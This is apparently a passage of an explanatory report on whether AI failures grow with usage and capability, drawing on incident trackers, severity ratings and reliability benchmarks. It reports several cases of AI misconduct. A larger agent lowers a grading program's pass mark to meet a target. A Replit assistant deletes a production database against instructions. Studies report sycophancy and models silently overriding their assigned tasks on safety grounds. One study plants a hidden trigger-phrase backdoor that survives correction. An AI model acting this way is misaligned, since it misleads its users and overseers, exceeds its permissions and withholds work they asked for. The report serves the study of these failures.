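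By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents had roughly doubled each year, while usage had grown by about 350% a year. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell by about 80% in two years. When the researchers left out any one series, the ratio still fell by at least 69%. When they left out two, it fell in 35 of the 36 versions, and they attribute the exception partly to missing data for 2023.

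The indices are rough measures, despite their consistent results. The number of banned accounts depends on how hard a company looks for misuse as well as how much there is. Spending can grow because customers buy more expensive models, and newer models process much more text for each question. Trout and colleagues also suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported as AI becomes routine, which would make the ratio fall even if AI got no safer.

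Their only comparison within a single company showed a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the number of actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

Even with these flaws, use has grown so much that the number of failures has very likely risen. If use of frontier AI grew nineteenfold in two years, the failure rate would have had to fall by about 95% to keep the number level, and none of these studies found a fall that large. The evidence that failures have become more frequent per use is much weaker. The estimates suggest a falling rate for chatbots and frontier AI, and are inconclusive for driverless cars. Only the deepfake study found a rise, and it concerns misuse and has the weakest measure of exposure.

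## Have failures become more severe, and is capability the cause?

In an incident count, a made-up refund policy counts the same as a death. AI could fail less often per use and still do more harm if each failure did more damage.

### Severity ratings

The language model behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker also rates how much harm each incident did. According to Mylius (2025), *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the model first summarises the reports on an incident and identifies the harms they describe. It then rates those harms in a separate step, without the commentary in the original reports, which had contributed to mistakes. Each incident gets ratings for ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

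Most ratings are low. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. Of these, 1,166 (78%) were rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 were rated 5.

Incidents with moderate or severe harm of several kinds have nevertheless increased every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*. But the database was also recording more incidents overall, so the number of serious ones could have grown without the average incident getting worse. Malicious actors also account for a growing proportion of these serious incidents, so part of the increase comes from misuse.

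A rising share of serious incidents would be better evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports something like this for toxic and malicious content, where the number of "negligible" ratings has fallen every year for seven years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that the share of incidents in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" risk tier has risen every year since 2022, to 4% in 2025. However, that tier describes a system's legal risk level, not how much harm it did.

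Even the share of recorded incidents that are severe can mislead, because journalists may stop covering minor mistakes as AI becomes routine. The incidents that still reach the database would then be more severe on average, although AI failures themselves had not changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative itself warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

The ratings are also uncertain. From spot checks, Mylius estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that well, but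 0.31 is weak agreement. Random errors would partly cancel out over more than a thousand incidents, but a consistent tendency to rate newer kinds of harm more severely could look like a trend.

### Are the worst losses growing?

The average incident may matter less than the worst ones. Trout and colleagues, who estimated that incidents per use of frontier AI had fallen, also argue that the largest losses are growing. Their examples begin in 2022, when an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families were also bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies, which Trout and colleagues expect could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

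A few chosen cases are weak evidence of a trend, and this series starts with an unusually mild case. Two entries on Yampolskiy's list, from 2015 and 2016, involved deaths. In the MIT data shown by Giudici and colleagues, a 2018 incident that harmed an aircraft's passengers and crew has a score of 4 for physical harm. Trout and colleagues could reply that they are concerned with frontier AI, which few people used before 2022. But the earliest failures of a new technology are likely to be mild, because people tend to try it on small tasks first.

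Legal costs are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a small company would pay less than a wealthy one for the same death. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements partly because the defendants are wealthy.

As failures become more frequent, the largest loss would probably grow even if the typical failure stayed the same. Suppose the chance that an incident costs more than x dollars is proportional to 1/x. If the number of incidents per year quadruples, the loss that one incident a year exceeds on average also quadruples. Trout and colleagues' incident index nearly quadrupled in two years, so a record loss nearly four times as large would have been unsurprising. Showing that failures themselves had become more dangerous would require evidence that a larger share of them exceeded some fixed loss.

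The distinction affects what insurers can cover. Losses from many independent, moderate risks tend to average out, but if a single loss can exceed everything else in the portfolio, selling more policies mainly adds more chances of ruin.

### From capability to consequences

Trout and colleagues blame the growing losses on capability improving faster than reliability. They cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on two benchmarks. It measured whether agents behaved the same way on repeated runs, handled small changes in their instructions or tools, predicted when they were likely to fail, and avoided harmful actions. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Larger models were generally more robust and better at estimating their own chances of success, but often less consistent.

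Reliability improved slightly, so an agent given the same work should fail a little less often. Failures could still get worse because people choose to give more capable systems larger tasks, as Scott and Yampolskiy argued in 2019.

Suppose a company uses an agent to draft routine e-mails. The agent makes a mistake in 5% of them, and each mistake costs $10, so the average cost is 50 cents per e-mail. Its successor makes mistakes only 2% of the time, so the company lets it approve payments, where each mistake costs $10,000. The average cost is now $200 per payment. The failure rate has fallen by more than half, but each mistake costs a thousand times as much because the company gave the new agent higher-stakes work.

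Access and supervision matter in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The same assistant could not have deleted anything if it had had read-only access. Longer tasks also leave more time between human checks. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. They also cite a survey in which only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

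Greater capability doesn't automatically lead to any of this. In another survey they cite, about 60% of business leaders had slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. A company can also buy a more capable model and give it the same permissions as the old one. Competition may make that hard, but companies and regulators can still change what AI is permitted to do without making it less capable.

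Capability more directly raises the maximum harm that a failure or misuse could cause, because some kinds of damage require skill. Anthropic's Mythos models, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A weaker model with the same access could not have done so.

The severity of a failure can also depend on how many businesses rely on the same model. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one of those models could affect thousands of businesses at once, however capable the model is.

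### Do more capable models fail more at the same task?

To separate capability from these human choices, researchers can give different models the same tasks under the same conditions. Many use model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), as a rough stand-in for capability.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how errors change in kind. They asked models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

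error = bias² + variance

The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance in its answers from one attempt to the next. The rest is bias, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an error-incoherence of zero.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. For example, a small model might have an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, so its incoherence is 25%. A larger model might have an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, so its incoherence is 60%. The larger model is more incoherent although its total error and variance are both lower.

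The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

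The effect of size was less uniform. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the size of these models increased.

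Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make individual failures harder to predict, but not necessarily more frequent. Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, but this helps agents less because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

#### Agents under pressure

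Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, studied a more specific failure, in which an agent breaks a rule to reach a target. They published the benchmark in December 2025 and have since updated it with 2026 models. It has 40 simulated workplace scenarios, each in two versions. In one version, the agent has instructions that it must reach the target. In the other, it only has an incentive to. Four language models score the agent's actions from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation.

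Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. In two families, the researchers compared a smaller model with a larger one:

| Family | Smaller model's violation rate | Larger model's violation rate | Runs where only the larger violated | Runs where only the smaller violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20 vs 120 billion parameters) | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 | 4 |
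| Qwen3.6 (27 billion vs Max-Preview) | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 | 13 |

The families moved in opposite directions, but the evidence for the improvement is stronger. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, and one as uneven as 13 to 1 only about 0.2% of the time. (This treats the runs as independent, which is generous, because each scenario supplies two of them.)

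Individual runs suggest how greater ability can either lead to misconduct or prevent it. In one scenario, at least 85% of students had to pass an assessment. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program, got a pass rate of 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found the setting for the pass mark and lowered it until everyone passed. In a medical scenario, the smaller Qwen model chose cheap tests for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever to stay within a budget. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency and ordered a scan, although this meant missing the budget target.

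Li and colleagues also compared new models with their 2025 predecessors. The violation rate rose in four model families and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok (from 40.0% to 62.8%) and GPT (from 6.3% to 21.2%) were clearly larger than chance. Average severity scores fell clearly in three families, GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test, so its rates are not estimates of how often agents break rules at work.

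#### The effort to correct a model

A developer can also train a model not to fail, so it matters how the cost of doing that grows. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this in a pilot whose analysis he had registered in advance. He used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and recorded how much additional training each needed to bring a failure below a fixed rate. He then fitted the relation

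effort = a × N^α

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant, and effort is the computing power used in the additional training. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model.

The largest model had 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. The last column applies each fitted exponent to that difference.

| Failure | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | α | Growth in effort |
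|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | ×0.8 |
| Stating a risky disposition, such as seeking power | between 37% and 48%, no clear trend | 0.48 | ×11 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view (sycophancy) | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | ×83 |

The exponent for sycophancy was too uncertain to classify. Its interval ran from 0.52 to 1.27, which corresponds to 13 to about 550 times the effort. Two more runs on the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83, but it still couldn't be classified. The other two results held in a second model family, Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters, though the dispositions result depended heavily on the smallest model.

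The result for false answers is probably less favorable than it looks. The largest model started at 12%, close to the 10% target, so it needed little correction. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became inconclusive. Effort also grew faster among the larger models than across the whole range, so the advantage may disappear at larger sizes.

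These exponents measure effort, not failures in the world. A failure that is easy to correct can still reach millions of people if the developer never notices it. Canale illustrated this by planting a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. When the corrective training included the phrase, at most 256 examples removed the behaviour. Without the phrase, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models he tested.

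#### More recent results

Two studies from October 2026 found other problems that grow with size. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* repeatedly trained Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on their own answers to harmful requests. Misalignment increased more in larger models. But the smaller models had complied with more harmful requests to begin with, so the larger models did not necessarily end up worse.

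*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models whose safety training leads them to silently override their assigned task. On safety topics, its measure of this behavior rose from 12.7 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 44.3 in the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 18.4 to 37.0 between two sizes of OLMo 3.

The comparisons by size mostly involve open models of up to 120 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. Within that range, larger models make fewer factual mistakes and fail less often at tasks with a known right answer, but they are more likely to agree with the user and to override a task on safety grounds. Rule-breaking under pressure can rise or fall with size, and Claude Opus 4.7, a highly capable model, avoided it throughout a demanding test. Greater capability therefore makes some failures more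 common and others less common, and developers' training choices can matter at least as much.

### What "proportionate" would require

Yampolskiy's forecast says more than that failures and capability both increase. For severity to be proportionate to capability, there would have to be a relation such as

severity = k × capability^β

with k constant and β equal to 1. If β were 0.5, severity would still rise with capability, but a system four times as capable would have failures only twice as severe.

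The meaning of β depends on how one measures capability. If capability is the length of task an agent can complete, and this doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. If the cost of a typical failure rises in proportion, it would go from $1,000 to $64,000. If capability is instead a benchmark score that starts at 50%, it can at most double, so the cost would reach at most $2,000. The forecast doesn't specify a unit of capability, so it is compatible with both figures.

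Severity also needs a scale on which the distances between ratings are meaningful. Giudici and colleagues point out that the MIT ratings put incidents in order, but a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2. Mylius adds that the same rating may not mean the same thing for different kinds of harm. Counting deaths or dollars lost would work better, though each measure leaves out much of what people care about.

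Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 20% of tasks gets the same score, 0.05, as one that commits high-severity violations in 5%, so they also report frequency and severity separately. They chose the weights themselves, so a relation fitted to these scores would partly reflect that choice.

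Canale's pilot shows that researchers can fit a relation of this form and state its uncertainty, at least for training effort in one family of models. Doing the same for real-world harm would require records of the losses each system caused, what it was allowed to do, how closely people supervised it and how much it was used. Researchers could then compare systems of different capability in similar jobs and estimate how much of any rise in severity came from the systems and how much from the jobs people gave them.
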